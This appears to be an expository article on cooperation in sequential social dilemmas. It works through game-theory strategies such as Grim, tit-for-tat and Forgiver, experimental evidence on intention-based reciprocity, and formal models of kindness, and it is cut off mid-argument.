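# Cooperation among AI agents in sequential dilemmas when intentions are attributed

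## Sequential dilemmas and strategies that respond only to moves

A sequential dilemma is a game in which the players move in turn, each gains by not helping the other, and both do better if both help than if neither does. Two farmers who need each other's labour in different weeks face such a dilemma, as do a buyer who has already paid and a seller who still holds the goods. Economists and biologists have long used these games to study cooperation between agents that cannot bind each other by contract. Computer scientists now have AI systems play the same games, using both programs that learn by trial and error and large language models that read the rules and the history of play, then choose moves.

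Much of the theory depends on reciprocity, which means answering help with help and harm with harm. An agent can reciprocate based only on what the other agent did, or it can also consider what the other agent meant. Considering what the other agent meant requires intention attribution, which is inferring from behaviour what an agent meant to do, why it did so, or what kind of agent it is. Strategies that respond only to moves are older and simpler, and they work surprisingly well, but they have difficulty when agents make mistakes.

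### One game, played at once and in turn

Suppose two players, A and B, can each choose whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A does not help | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call helping "cooperating" and not helping "defecting", and they call any game with this ranking of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. The version with a fixed cost and a fixed benefit is called the donation game. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, use it for games in which players take turns, because the cost and benefit of one player's help do not depend on what the other does before or after.

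Suppose first that A and B choose at the same time. If B helps, A gets 2 by helping and 3 by not helping. If B does not help, A gets −1 by helping and 0 by not helping. Either way, A gets 1 more by not helping, and the same is true for B. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both end with 0, when they could each have had 2. This outcome, mutual defection, is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

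Taking turns lets B make help depend on what A has done, but in a single round this does not solve the problem. The argument, called backward induction, starts from the last move. If A has helped, B already has 3, and helping back would reduce that to 2. If A has not helped, helping would take B from 0 to −1. B therefore never helps. A can work this out in advance, so A does not help either, since helping would leave A with −1 instead of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same reasoning in David Hume, who described two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps with the other's harvest, and both lose their crops "for want of mutual confidence and security".

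If B could commit to the plan "do whatever A did", A would do best to help and both would get 2. But B has no selfish reason to carry out the plan once A has helped, and A knows it. The argument requires that B cares only about B's own payoff and that A is sure of this. If B also wants to repay a kindness, or if A thinks that B might, the induction can fail.

### The trust game

A similar game puts all the risk on the first mover. A has one unit and can hold it or send it to B. If A sends it, the unit triples, and B can keep all 3 units or return 2. Measured as changes from the starting point, the payoffs to A and B are (0, 0) if A holds, (1, 1) if A sends and B returns, and (−1, 3) if A sends and B keeps.

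Trust means making oneself vulnerable in the expectation of a return, and trustworthiness means giving that return when one could keep everything. In this game only A can show trust and only B can show trustworthiness. Backward induction gives the same result as before. B would keep everything because B prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, so A holds.

But the trust game differs from the helping game in two ways that matter for explaining B's behaviour. B has a decision to make only if A sends, and sending creates the whole surplus, while returning only moves 2 units from B to A. If B cared about the two players' total payoff, B would help in the helping game, because that raises the total by 2, but would be indifferent between returning and keeping in the trust game. A return therefore needs another explanation. Reciprocity is the natural candidate, although Isoni and Sugden (2019), in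 *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, argue that a standard model of it cannot explain mutually beneficial trust here.

### Repetition and permanent retaliation

Playing repeatedly changes the incentives because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. It matters whether they know when the game will end. If they know it lasts exactly ten rounds, they treat the tenth as a single game and nobody helps in it. Nothing done in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so nobody helps in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

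People do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. Language models follow the argument even less. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told five models that a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma would last exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated to the end, and GPT-5 defected only in the last round.

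The standard way to remove the known ending is to have the game continue after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability, and otherwise stop. One strategy is permanent retaliation, which the literature calls "Grim". A player using it helps until either player has failed to help, then never helps again. John Nash described it in his comments on an early experiment with the game, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950.

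Suppose both players use permanent retaliation in the simultaneous game. A player who keeps helping expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round. After that the partner never helps again, the best reply to such a partner is not to help either, and every later round pays 0. Helping is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. With a general cost c and benefit b the condition is (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or

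δ ≥ c/b.

The threshold of δ = 1/3 is low, since a game then lasts one and a half rounds on average. It stays the same when players take turns, provided that chance decides whether the game continues after each pair of moves. The second mover is then tempted to defect, because that player can take the payoff of 3 and give up future cooperation. A first mover who defects gains nothing, because the second mover retaliates in the same round.

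This result shows only that cooperation can last among players who already expect it. Never helping is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments and found cooperation more likely where an equilibrium can support it. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, point to earlier work suggesting a stricter test, in which permanent retaliation must do better than never helping against a partner who is equally likely to be using either. In the helping game, permanent retaliation earns 2/(1 − δ) against itself and −1 against a partner who never helps, while never helping earns 3 and 0 against the same partners. The test therefore requires 2/(1 − δ) − 1 ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is possible, but a player who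 thinks the partner is equally likely to be using either strategy expects to earn more by never helping.

### Tit-for-tat and its variants

The drawback of permanent retaliation is that a single lapse ends cooperation for good. A tit-for-tat player helps in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so a partner who resumes helping gets help again. The strategy became famous in the early 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Tit-for-tat scored highest, and it won again in a second tournament whose 63 entrants all knew the results of the first. Its reputation has slipped since. In the closest replication, part of a series of anniversary tournaments in 2004 and 2005, it finished fourteenth of fifty.

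A player using generous tit-for-tat always answers help with help, but also helps with some probability q after a defection. In a long game, a partner who defects once saves 1 but lowers the chance of receiving help next time from certainty to q, an expected loss of 3(1 − q). Helping remains worthwhile for the partner as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 1, so q can be at most 2/3. When q is exactly 2/3, a partner who never helps receives 2 per round on average, the same as one who always helps. The limit depends heavily on the payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0 in place of 3, 2, 0 and −1), the corresponding formula allows the player to forgive at most a third of defections.

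A player using win-stay-lose-shift repeats their last move if it earned them a good payoff (3 or 2) and switches if it earned them a bad one (0 or −1), so they help whenever both players made the same move in the last round. In simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1993, 90% of runs of the simultaneous game settled into steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay-lose-shift dominated most of those. The strategy does badly against a partner who never helps, because it helps that partner every other round.

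Each of these strategies depends on at most the last move of each player, so once play is under way, it can be described by four probabilities of helping, one for each combination of those moves.

| Strategy | Both helped | Only I helped | Only my partner helped | Neither helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
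| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### What a single mistake does

So far, every player has carried out the move it chose. Now suppose an execution error turns each intended move into its opposite with probability ε. A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 2 A means to help but fails to. The table shows the moves from that round on, assuming no further errors. When the players take turns, A moves first.

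| Round | Moves at the same time (A, B) | Payoffs | Moves in turn (A, then B) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | help, help | 2, 2 | help, help | 2, 2 |
| 2 | no help (error), help | 3, −1 | no help (error), no help | 0, 0 |
| 3 | help, no help | −1, 3 | no help, no help | 0, 0 |
| 4 | no help, help | 3, −1 | no help, no help | 0, 0 |

When A and B move at the same time, in round 3 B copies A's failure to help, while A copies the help that B gave in round 2. In round 4 they swap roles again. Each is now retaliating against the other's retaliation, though neither chose to start the conflict, and the average payoff has dropped from 2 to 1. The result is worse when they take turns, because B copies the failure at once, A copies B, and neither helps again until one of them does so by mistake.

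Making errors rarer does not fix tit-for-tat in a long enough game, because it delays the accidental repair of cooperation as well as the first breakdown. For any error rate ε above 0 and below 1/2, the average payoff of two tit-for-tat players in the simultaneous game approaches that of two players who toss coins, which here is (2 + 0 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1.

Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated the damage for these same payoffs, with strict turns, a 5% error rate and 100 rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 104.5 points each, while two players who always try to help earn 190.0. Win-stay-lose-shift earns only slightly more than tit-for-tat, at 106.5. In the simultaneous game, it recovers from an error quickly. If A fails to help in round 2, A repeats the move that earned 3 points and B switches, so both get 0 in round 3. Both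 then switch, and by round 4 both are helping. This recovery fails when players take turns, because it depends on both reacting to the same last round.

Forgiver, the strategy in the paper's title, does much better. It withholds help once after a defection and then offers it again whatever the partner did. If A defects by mistake, B withholds help once, A withholds once in reply, and both go back to helping. Two Forgivers earn 174.8 points each. In the paper's evolutionary model, where strategies with higher payoffs spread, 77% of random starting populations ended in a cooperative mixture of mostly Forgivers.

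But forgiving players can be exploited. A player who never intends to help earns 24.8 points against a tit-for-tat player and 148.4 against a Forgiver, who loses 36.1. Park and colleagues calculate how much forgiveness is sustainable when players take turns and make errors. Among strategies that remember only each player's last move, only those that randomise can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, and in the helping game even these no longer exist once the error rate ε reaches 1/3. Generous tit-for-tat is one such strategy, with a forgiveness rate of 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b), or about 63% at a 5% error rate. If it forgave more often, its opponent would earn more by defecting than by cooperating.

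The limit exists because B must forgive slips and deliberate defections at the same rate. When B responds in round 2, B knows only that no help came. If B also knew whether A had meant to help, B could forgive every slip and no deliberate defection, and generosity would no longer invite exploitation. Rand and colleagues showed human players each other's intended moves in a repeated simultaneous game where one move in eight went wrong, and cooperation rose to the level of games without errors.

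Outside the laboratory, players can't see each other's intended moves, so they have to infer from behaviour whether a move was a mistake. Even when a move goes as planned, the motive can be unclear, since A may help B out of goodwill or only to secure B's help later. Inferring intentions is harder than copying the other player's last move, and the inference can be wrong, which raises the question of what an agent could gain from it.

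## What is attributed: the intended move, the motive and the disposition

The word "intention" can refer to three things. An intended move is what an agent chose to do, before any execution error. A motive is the reason for that choice, such as benefiting the partner or securing a later return. A disposition is the agent's lasting preferences or strategy, which game theorists call its "type". All three can help explain why agent A helped agent B, but B needs different evidence to learn about each.

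To work out the intended move, B needs to know how often moves go wrong and how often A normally helps. If A almost always helps and one move in twenty goes wrong, a single failure to help was probably a slip. To work out the motive, B needs to know what A stood to gain. If A will need B's help tomorrow, A has a selfish reason to help today, but if they will never interact again, that reason disappears. A single move rarely reveals a disposition, because generous and selfish agents often act alike. B learns more by watching A in several situations, especially ones where a selfish agent would have no reason to help.

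B can therefore be right about one of these and wrong about another. B may see correctly that A meant to help, but mistake a calculated favour for goodwill. B may recognise real goodwill, but conclude that A is generous to everyone when A is generous only to friends. If B rightly thinks A is generous, B may excuse a deliberate refusal as a slip.

### The same help in four cases

The table lists four ways in which A's help could come about in the helping game. B gains 3 in all of them.

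| How the help came about | Intended move | Likely motive | What it suggests about A's disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose to help and expected nothing back | Help | To benefit B | Generous, at least towards B |
| Helping was A's only option | None, because A had no choice | None | Nothing |
| A meant not to help, but an error reversed the move | No help | To save the cost of 1 | Probably selfish |
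| A helped in order to get help worth 3 in return | Help | To gain 2 overall | Little, because a selfish agent would do the same |

If B looks only at executed moves, all four cases look the same. Knowing the intended move lets B tell the accident from the free gift, but not the calculated favour from the free gift, since A meant to help in both. To distinguish those two, B has to consider the motive.

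People judge the same division differently depending on whether the person who made it had a choice. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students to imagine that someone had divided 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate the division from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). Receiving 8 francs scored 62.0 on average when the other person could have chosen any division, but 41.1 when it was the only one available. Receiving 2 francs scored −71.9 when freely chosen and −31.5 when there was no alternative. Falk and Fischbacher conclude that an action signals a fair or unfair intention only if the person could have chosen between a fair and an unfair action and had full control over the choice. But the ratings were well away from zero even when there was no choice, so the students also cared about how much they received.

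### Why payoffs alone cannot explain the difference

The students rated imaginary situations and had no money at stake. When real money is at stake, a simpler theory can explain much of what looks like reciprocity. In this theory, people have preferences over the final payoffs, including other people's. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, call such preferences outcome-based and find that they explain well why people share money with strangers, reject insultingly low offers and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

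The best-known example is inequality aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put into a formal model in 1999. In a game with two players, B's utility is B's own payoff, minus α times any amount by which A is ahead, minus β times any amount by which B is ahead. Suppose that A has helped in the helping game. If B does not help back, A has −1 and B has 3, so B is ahead by 4 and B's utility is 3 − 4β. If B helps back, both have 2 and B's utility is 2. B therefore helps back when

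2 > 3 − 4β, or β > 1/4.

If A has not helped, B can also not help, which leaves both players at 0 and gives B a utility of 0. Helping would leave B with −1 and A with 3, for a utility of −1 − 4α, so B does not help. An inequality-averse B with β above 1/4 therefore copies A's move, as a tit-for-tat player would, regardless of why A made it.

The four cases show where this explanation fails. In each, B chooses between the same two results: −1 for A and 3 for B, or 2 for each. If B cares only about payoffs, B must give the same reply every time, even when B wants to raise the total payoff or help whoever has less.

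An agent shows intention-based reciprocity only if its reply changes when the intention changes and the outcome does not. The outcome here includes both players' payoffs and everything B can do next, since a difference in any of these could change the reply of an agent that ignores intentions.

The test is easiest to interpret in a game played once. Rand and colleagues point out that a player who only wants to maximise money would ignore intentions in such a game. In a repeated game, a selfish player may also respond to intentions, because they help predict the partner's next move.

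### Replacing a choice with chance

Experimenters can change the intention without changing the outcome by letting chance make the first move. Blount (1995) did this in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. According to Charness and Levine's (2004) summary of the result in *The Road to Hell*, responders accepted substantially lower offers from a random device than from a proposer who stood to gain from the offer.

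*Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) describes two weaknesses in the experiment. First, participants who faced human proposers, unlike those who faced the random device, had to decide both as proposer and as responder before learning their role, so they had to put themselves in the proposer's position. Second, in one condition the experimenters made the offers that supposedly came from other people, and some participants may have noticed.

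Falk and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They gave A and B 12 points each, worth one Swiss franc per point. A could take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenters tripled anything A gave. B could then reward A by giving A points, or punish A by spending 1 point for every 3 that A lost. A chose the move in one treatment, and in the other an experimenter rolled two dice in front of B to determine it.

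The dice followed the pattern of choices that people had made in an earlier experiment, and B saw this pattern in both treatments. Otherwise, B might have punished A after a bad roll because the dice seemed unfair, or might have expected people to behave better than the dice. The table shows how much B changed A's payoff on average, in points.

| A's move | A chose it | Dice determined it |
|---|---|---|
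| Take 6 | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| Take 3 | −4.70 | −2.26 |
| Neither | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Give 3 | +2.64 | −0.30 |
| Give 6 | +6.55 | +1.39 |

When A took 6 points, A had 18 and B had 6, whether A or the dice had chosen the move. Inequality aversion therefore predicts the same punishment in both treatments, but B punished A more than five times as heavily when A had chosen. Across all of A's possible moves, each extra point that A gave raised B's response by about 1.2 points when A chose and by about 0.3 when the dice did. Roughly a quarter of the response thus remained when A had not chosen the move, although the estimate of 0.3 is only weakly significant.

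When dice determined A's move, 30% of the 23 second movers ignored it and kept all their points. None of the 33 did so when a person chose the move. The share who rewarded giving or punished taking was 76% when a person chose and 39% when the dice did. So some people respond to intentions and would otherwise act selfishly, while others also respond to the outcome.

The size of the effect is less certain, because B had to state a reply to each of A's 13 possible moves before learning the actual one. Charness and Levine object that participants who see many cases side by side may give the answers they think the experimenter expects. Falk and colleagues also acknowledge a referee's concern that people may get angry about bad luck only once they have suffered it, in which case the method would exaggerate the effect of intentions. *When Fairness Matters* (Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak, 2023) confirms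 that outcomes matter as well, since responders in its ultimatum experiment were more likely to reject unequal offers whether proposers had chosen them or a lottery had assigned them.

### Removing the alternative

In 2003, Kevin McCabe, Mary Rigdon and Vernon Smith had people play an ordinary trust game and a version in which the first mover had to trust. The second mover faced the same choice in both, but trusting could reveal something about the first mover only in the ordinary game. Of the 27 first movers who had a choice, 17 trusted. When first movers had no choice, only about a third of second movers cooperated.

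*Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* (Cox and Deck, 2006) describes a trust game in which the first mover could end the game with $10 for each player or let the second mover choose between two divisions of $40. One gave $15 to the first mover and $25 to the second, and the other gave all $40 to the second mover. After a voluntary first move, 21 of 33 second movers (64%) chose the $15/$25 division. When there was no first move and participants only chose between the two divisions, 8 of 24 (33%) did.

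Besides changing the intention, this comparison removes the possibility of both players ending with $10. Cox and Deck therefore added a version in which a coin flip replaced the first mover's decision and the $10 outcome remained possible. Only 7 of 20 second movers (35%) shared, so the $10 outcome does not seem to matter unless someone has deliberately given it up.

A small change to the alternatives can have a similar effect even when a person makes every offer. Falk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which proposers could either keep 8 points and give the responder 2, or choose one alternative division. When the alternative was 5 points each, responders rejected the 8–2 division 44% of the time. When the alternative was 10 points for the proposer and none for the responder, they rejected it only 9% of the time. One objection to the experiments with dice and coins is that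 people may simply be more generous towards someone who had no say in what happened. This result answers that objection, because the proposer always had a choice. Economists' formal definitions of kindness include such comparisons between an offer and its alternatives.

### Good intentions and bad luck

As Rand and colleagues note, an intention in these designs is either present or absent, but it never conflicts with the outcome. Charness and Levine created such conflicts in *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (2007). A "firm" chose to pay a "worker" either $4 or $8, and a coin flip then raised or lowered the wage by $2. A worker could therefore receive $6 from a generous firm after an unlucky flip or from a mean firm after a lucky one. After seeing both the firm's choice and the result of the flip, the worker could spend $1 to raise or lower the firm's payoff by $4.

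In the first version, the firm's payoff did not depend on the coin, so a generous firm had $4 left and a mean one had $8. A worker who disliked inequality would have had a reason to treat them differently. In the second version, the firm gained whatever the coin took from the worker and paid whatever the coin added, so the middle two rows of the table have identical payoffs for both players.

| Wage the firm chose | Coin flip | Firm and worker then have | Workers who punished | Workers who rewarded |
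|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Bad for worker | $12, $2 | 42% | 2% |
| $4 | Good for worker | $8, $6 | 40% | 2% |
| $8 | Bad for worker | $8, $6 | 9% | 14% |
| $8 | Good for worker | $4, $10 | 5% | 58% |

Workers punished 40% of the time if the firm had chosen the low wage and 9% of the time if it had chosen the high wage, although the payoffs were the same in both cases ($6 for the worker and $8 for the firm). The comparison is based on only 62 decisions, but the difference is statistically significant, and the first version of the experiment produced a similar pattern.

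Luck made almost no difference to how often workers punished a low wage, but a large difference to how often they rewarded a generous firm. They did so 58% of the time when they had been lucky and the firm had not, and 14% of the time when the firm had been lucky and they had not. Rewards therefore seem to depend on both a good intention and a comfortable outcome, whereas a bad intention was enough for punishment.

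Gago (2020), in *Reciprocity and Uncertainty*, tried to measure how much of the response to a bad outcome is dislike of inequality. One player divided 100 points, and the other could then pay to add to or subtract from the first player's points. In one treatment, the first player chose between an equal split and a lottery with a 5/6 chance of an 80–20 split in their own favour and a 1/6 chance of an equal split. Recipients punished those who chose the lottery even when it produced an equal split. In another treatment, the kind choice was a lottery that usually produced an equal split but sometimes an 80–20 split. When the result was 80–20, recipients subtracted about as many points as when a random device alone had produced that split. They seem to have forgiven the first player for the bad luck but still subtracted points because they disliked the inequality.

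Not every study finds that people punish failed attempts to be unkind. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher found in 2012 that people did not punish someone who had delegated a decision to another person or a random device if the result was fair. Gago suggests that delegating was not clearly unkind in their experiment, whereas choosing a lottery that will probably take most of the money is clearly unkind.

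In all of these studies, recipients saw what the other player had chosen. Cox and Deck also ran a trust game that hid this choice. After the first mover had decided whether to trust, there was a 25% chance that the computer would reverse the decision, and the second mover learned only the result. Of 20 second movers who had the chance to share, 11 (55%) did. This is not significantly lower than the 64% in the ordinary trust game, which Cox and Deck interpret as second movers giving first movers the benefit of the doubt.

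However, the result is also what one would expect if second movers weighed the chance that trust was intentional against the chance that it was accidental. Of 59 first movers, 20 chose to trust, and the computer would leave about 15 of those decisions unchanged. It would also reverse about 10 of the 39 decisions not to trust, so about 61% of the apparent acts of trust would be intentional. If second movers shared 64% of the time after intentional trust and 34% after accidental trust, as in the other experiments, about 52% would share overall. With only 20 decisions, it is impossible to distinguish this weighing from giving the benefit of the doubt.

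### Motives and dispositions

Charness and Levine's workers knew which wage the firm had chosen, but not why. An experiment on motives has to hold both the outcome and the intended move constant. *Testing Theories of Reciprocity* (Stanca, Bruni and Corazzini, 2007) did this in a game with the same ratio of cost to benefit as the helping game. A and B each had 20 tokens. A could send any number to B, who received three times as many, and B could then do the same for A. In one treatment, both players knew from the start that B would have a turn. In the other, the experimenters announced B's turn only after A had sent the tokens, so B knew that A could not have been hoping for a return.

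A sent 7.6 tokens on average when a return was possible and 4.5 when it seemed impossible, which suggests that some of the giving was strategic. B's replies correlated more strongly with A's gift when A could not have expected anything back (0.52) than when A knew that B would have a turn (0.35). In the treatment where A knew this, 6 of 24 second movers planned replies unrelated to the gift, compared with 1 of 24 in the other.

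This evidence is weaker than the evidence on intended moves. Some tests comparing individual players fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The median reply across all possible gifts was also the same in both treatments, at 4 tokens, so a selfless motive made B's replies more sensitive to the size of the gift but not larger overall.

Dispositions are even harder to isolate in a game played once. If A chooses to take 6 points, B learns that A meant to take them and that A is probably the kind of person who takes things, but B learns neither if a roll of the dice decides. Falk and colleagues point out that models in which players respond only to each other's estimated dispositions therefore predict the main difference between their two treatments. These models cannot explain why four second movers both rewarded and punished A after rolls of the dice, but they could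 plausibly explain much of the other behaviour.

Telling whether B is responding to A's move or to A's disposition requires B to have independent evidence of what A is usually like. Suppose B has watched one partner treat others generously and another exploit them, and each now deliberately takes 6 points from B. B will punish both equally if B responds only to the intended move, but will be more lenient towards the generous partner, who has acted out of character, if B responds to disposition.

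## Kindness as a matter of beliefs and alternatives

A model of intention-based reciprocity needs a measure of how kind a move is. Suppose A chooses a division that gives A and B 1 unit each. As Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) point out in *Modelling Kindness*, this is kind if A could have taken 3 and left B with nothing, but unkind if A could have given B all 3. In this literature, kindness is how much an agent believes it is giving another, compared with what it could have given.

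Students in Falk and Fischbacher's survey rated the kindness of the same offer differently depending on what else the other person could have given. Receiving 2 of the 10 francs scored −70.6 when the other person could also have given 5 or 8, −47.7 when the only alternative was to give 8 and keep 2, and −9.1 when every alternative was worse for the student.

Kindness also depends on what the giver believes. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, describe a game in which A can either stop, which gives B a payoff of 1, or hand the move to B, who then has one reply that gives B 2 and another that gives B less than 1. When A hands over the move, A means to make B better off if A expects the first reply, but worse off if A expects the second.

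B can see A's move and A's alternatives, but to judge A's kindness, B also has to guess what A expected B to do next. This guess is a second-order belief, which is a belief about what another agent believes.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In ordinary game theory, beliefs help players predict each other's moves, but payoffs depend only on the moves. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed psychological game theory, in which a player's utility can also depend directly on beliefs, including second-order beliefs. In equilibrium, all players do the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct.

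*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) uses this framework to model reciprocity and gives an example of why ordinary payoffs are not enough. Two people want to spend the evening together, but Player 1 prefers opera and Player 2 prefers boxing. Suppose Player 2 goes to the boxing. If Player 1 thinks Player 2 expected them to meet there, Player 1 has no grievance and would rather go to the boxing too. If Player 1 thinks Player 2 expected them to meet at the opera, Player 2 seems to have spoiled the evening on purpose, and Player 1 may prefer to go to the opera alone. Player 2 makes the same move in both cases, but Player 1's preferences are reversed, so payoffs that depend only on moves cannot represent them.

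Rabin's model covers games in which two players choose at the same time. Given what A expects B to do, each of A's moves would give B a certain payoff. The midpoint between the highest and lowest of these, leaving out options that would be worse for both players, is B's "equitable payoff". A's kindness is the amount by which A's move exceeds or falls short of the midpoint, divided by the width of the range. Each player then maximises

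own payoff + (other's perceived kindness) × (1 + own kindness).

A gains utility from being kind if B seems kind, and from being unkind if B seems unkind. The constant 1 in Rabin's utility function does not affect behaviour. Rabin includes it so that a player who has been treated badly ends up worse off even after taking revenge.

Suppose that A and B play the helping game simultaneously and that one unit of payoff is worth X in utility. If both help, each gives the other 2 when they could have given −1, so each has a kindness of 1.5/3 = 1/2. A player who stops helping gains X, but their kindness falls from 1/2 to −1/2, which lowers their utility by 1/2. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium if X is at most 1/2. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium at any X, because each player is denying the other 3 units, and refusing in return both gives a higher payoff and satisfies the wish to retaliate.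 Only mutual refusal is an equilibrium when X is above 1/2, which is consistent with Rabin's intention that fairness should matter less as the stakes rise.

If B has no choice but to help, B's kindness is zero and A does not help back. This fits the finding that people respond less to forced moves, but not the finding that some people still respond to them.

### Why a refusal has to change beliefs

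Rabin's model has a problem when the players move in turn, because it treats a player's whole plan as a single choice made before play starts. Suppose B plans to help whatever A does. A would get 3 by refusing and 2 by helping, but if X is small enough, A gives up the extra unit to return B's kindness. B sees that A is giving B 2 when A could have left B with −1, so B is happy to help. Both players are doing the best they can, so the pair of plans is an equilibrium.

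B's promise to help even after a refusal is implausible, because B would give up 1 to give 3 to someone who had just refused to help. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger note that experimenters have almost never observed this. The equilibrium holds because A never refuses, so B never has to keep the promise and loses nothing by making it.

Requiring B to choose the best reply at every point in the game only partly solves the problem, because B might still want to help after a refusal if B still believed that A was kind. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore specify how beliefs change during play. Once A has moved, B is certain that A made that move and treats it as deliberate. B keeps its belief about what A expected B to do next, recalculates A's kindness, and acts on the result. A refusal then looks unkind whatever A expected, so B has no reason to help.

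This rule leaves no room for execution errors, since it treats every failure to help as intentional. *Perfect Sequential Reciprocity and Dynamic Consistency* (Penta, 2008) analyses a side effect of the rule in longer games. In Penta's example, player 1 can end the game immediately for a payoff of 0, or let player 2 move and then move again. If player 2 expects the game to end immediately, player 2's plan for a later move affects nobody, and player 1 considers it neutral. But if the game continues and player 2 makes that move, player 1 considers it unkind and may take revenge, accepting a payoff of −1 instead of 2. Player 1 would have liked to continue and collect the 2, but can't count on doing so when the time comes.

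Penta attributes this reversal to the updating rule, not to reciprocity itself, and proposes a refinement in which every move has at least a tiny chance of occurring. In the helping game each player moves only once, so the reversal can't happen.

### The helping game in sequence

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger define kindness without dividing by the width of the range:

- **Equitable payoff:** the midpoint between the most and the least that A believes A could give B.
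- **Kindness:** what A believes A is giving B, minus the equitable payoff.
- **Perceived kindness:** B's estimate of A's kindness, which B calculates from what B thinks A believes.
- **Utility:** B's own payoff + Y × (B's kindness to A) × (A's perceived kindness to B).

The weight Y measures how much B cares about reciprocity, and a selfish B has a Y of zero. The least that A could give is calculated without wasteful options. If they counted, refusing to help would look generous whenever A could have destroyed 1,000 units belonging to each player. Rabin uses a different rule to exclude options, and the choice of rule affects whether trusting someone counts as kind.

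Suppose first that A has refused. B can now get at most 0, but would have received at least 2 if A had helped. A's refusal is therefore unkind whatever A expected B to do. Helping would lower B's payoff by 1 and would also be kind to an agent who has been unkind, so B does not help at any value of Y.

Now suppose that A has helped, and let q be the probability of a return that B thinks A expected. B receives 2 if B helps back and 3 otherwise, so A expected to give B

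2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q.

Refusing would have given B 0. The equitable payoff is therefore (3 − q)/2, and A's perceived kindness is also (3 − q)/2.

B can give A 2 by helping back or −1 by not doing so. The midpoint is 1/2, so B's kindness is 3/2 for helping and −3/2 for not helping. B's utility is

- 2 + Y × (3/2) × (3 − q)/2 for helping back, and
- 3 − Y × (3/2) × (3 − q)/2 for not helping back.

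Helping back is at least as good when (3/2)Y(3 − q) ≥ 1, or

Y(3 − q) ≥ 2/3.

In equilibrium, A's expectation is correct and B knows what it is, so q is also the probability that B actually helps back. If B always returns help, q = 1 and the condition becomes Y ≥ 1/3. If B never does, q = 0 and the condition must not hold strictly, so Y ≤ 2/9. In between, B must be indifferent between the two replies, which gives

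q = 3 − 2/(3Y).

| B's concern for reciprocity, Y | Probability that B returns help, q |
|---|---|
| 2/9 or less | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | 7/9 |
| 1/3 or more | 1 |

For a general cost c and benefit b, the two thresholds are 2c/b² and 2c/(b(b − c)). In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's example, help has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, so the thresholds are 1/2 and 1, as they report.

The middle range exists because A's help seems less kind if A expected more back. With Y = 1/4, A's kindness is 1 if A was sure of a return. Helping back then adds only 0.75 to B's reciprocity payoff, less than the 1 B gives up by helping, so B refuses. If A expected nothing back, A's kindness is 1.5 and helping back adds 1.125, so B helps. Either expectation would therefore be wrong. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger interpret q as the share of people in B's position who return help, rather than as B choosing at random.

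The value of Y is meaningful only relative to the units of payoff. If every payoff doubles, the material terms double but the reciprocity term quadruples, because it multiplies two kindnesses. The thresholds for Y therefore halve, and a person with a fixed Y becomes more willing to reciprocate as the stakes rise, contrary to what Rabin assumed. In *A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity*, an earlier version of the model, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (1998) mention that this could be remedied by taking the square root of the absolute value of the product of the kindnesses and restoring the product's sign. That would make the stakes irrelevant here, but it complicates the calculations.

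### Self-fulfilling expectations

B's behaviour in the helping game is unique for almost every value of Y, but A's may not be. A selfish A expects 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from helping and 0 from refusing, so it helps if q is above 1/3, which requires B's Y to be above 1/4. When B's Y is at least 1/3, B is certain to return help, but A may still refuse.

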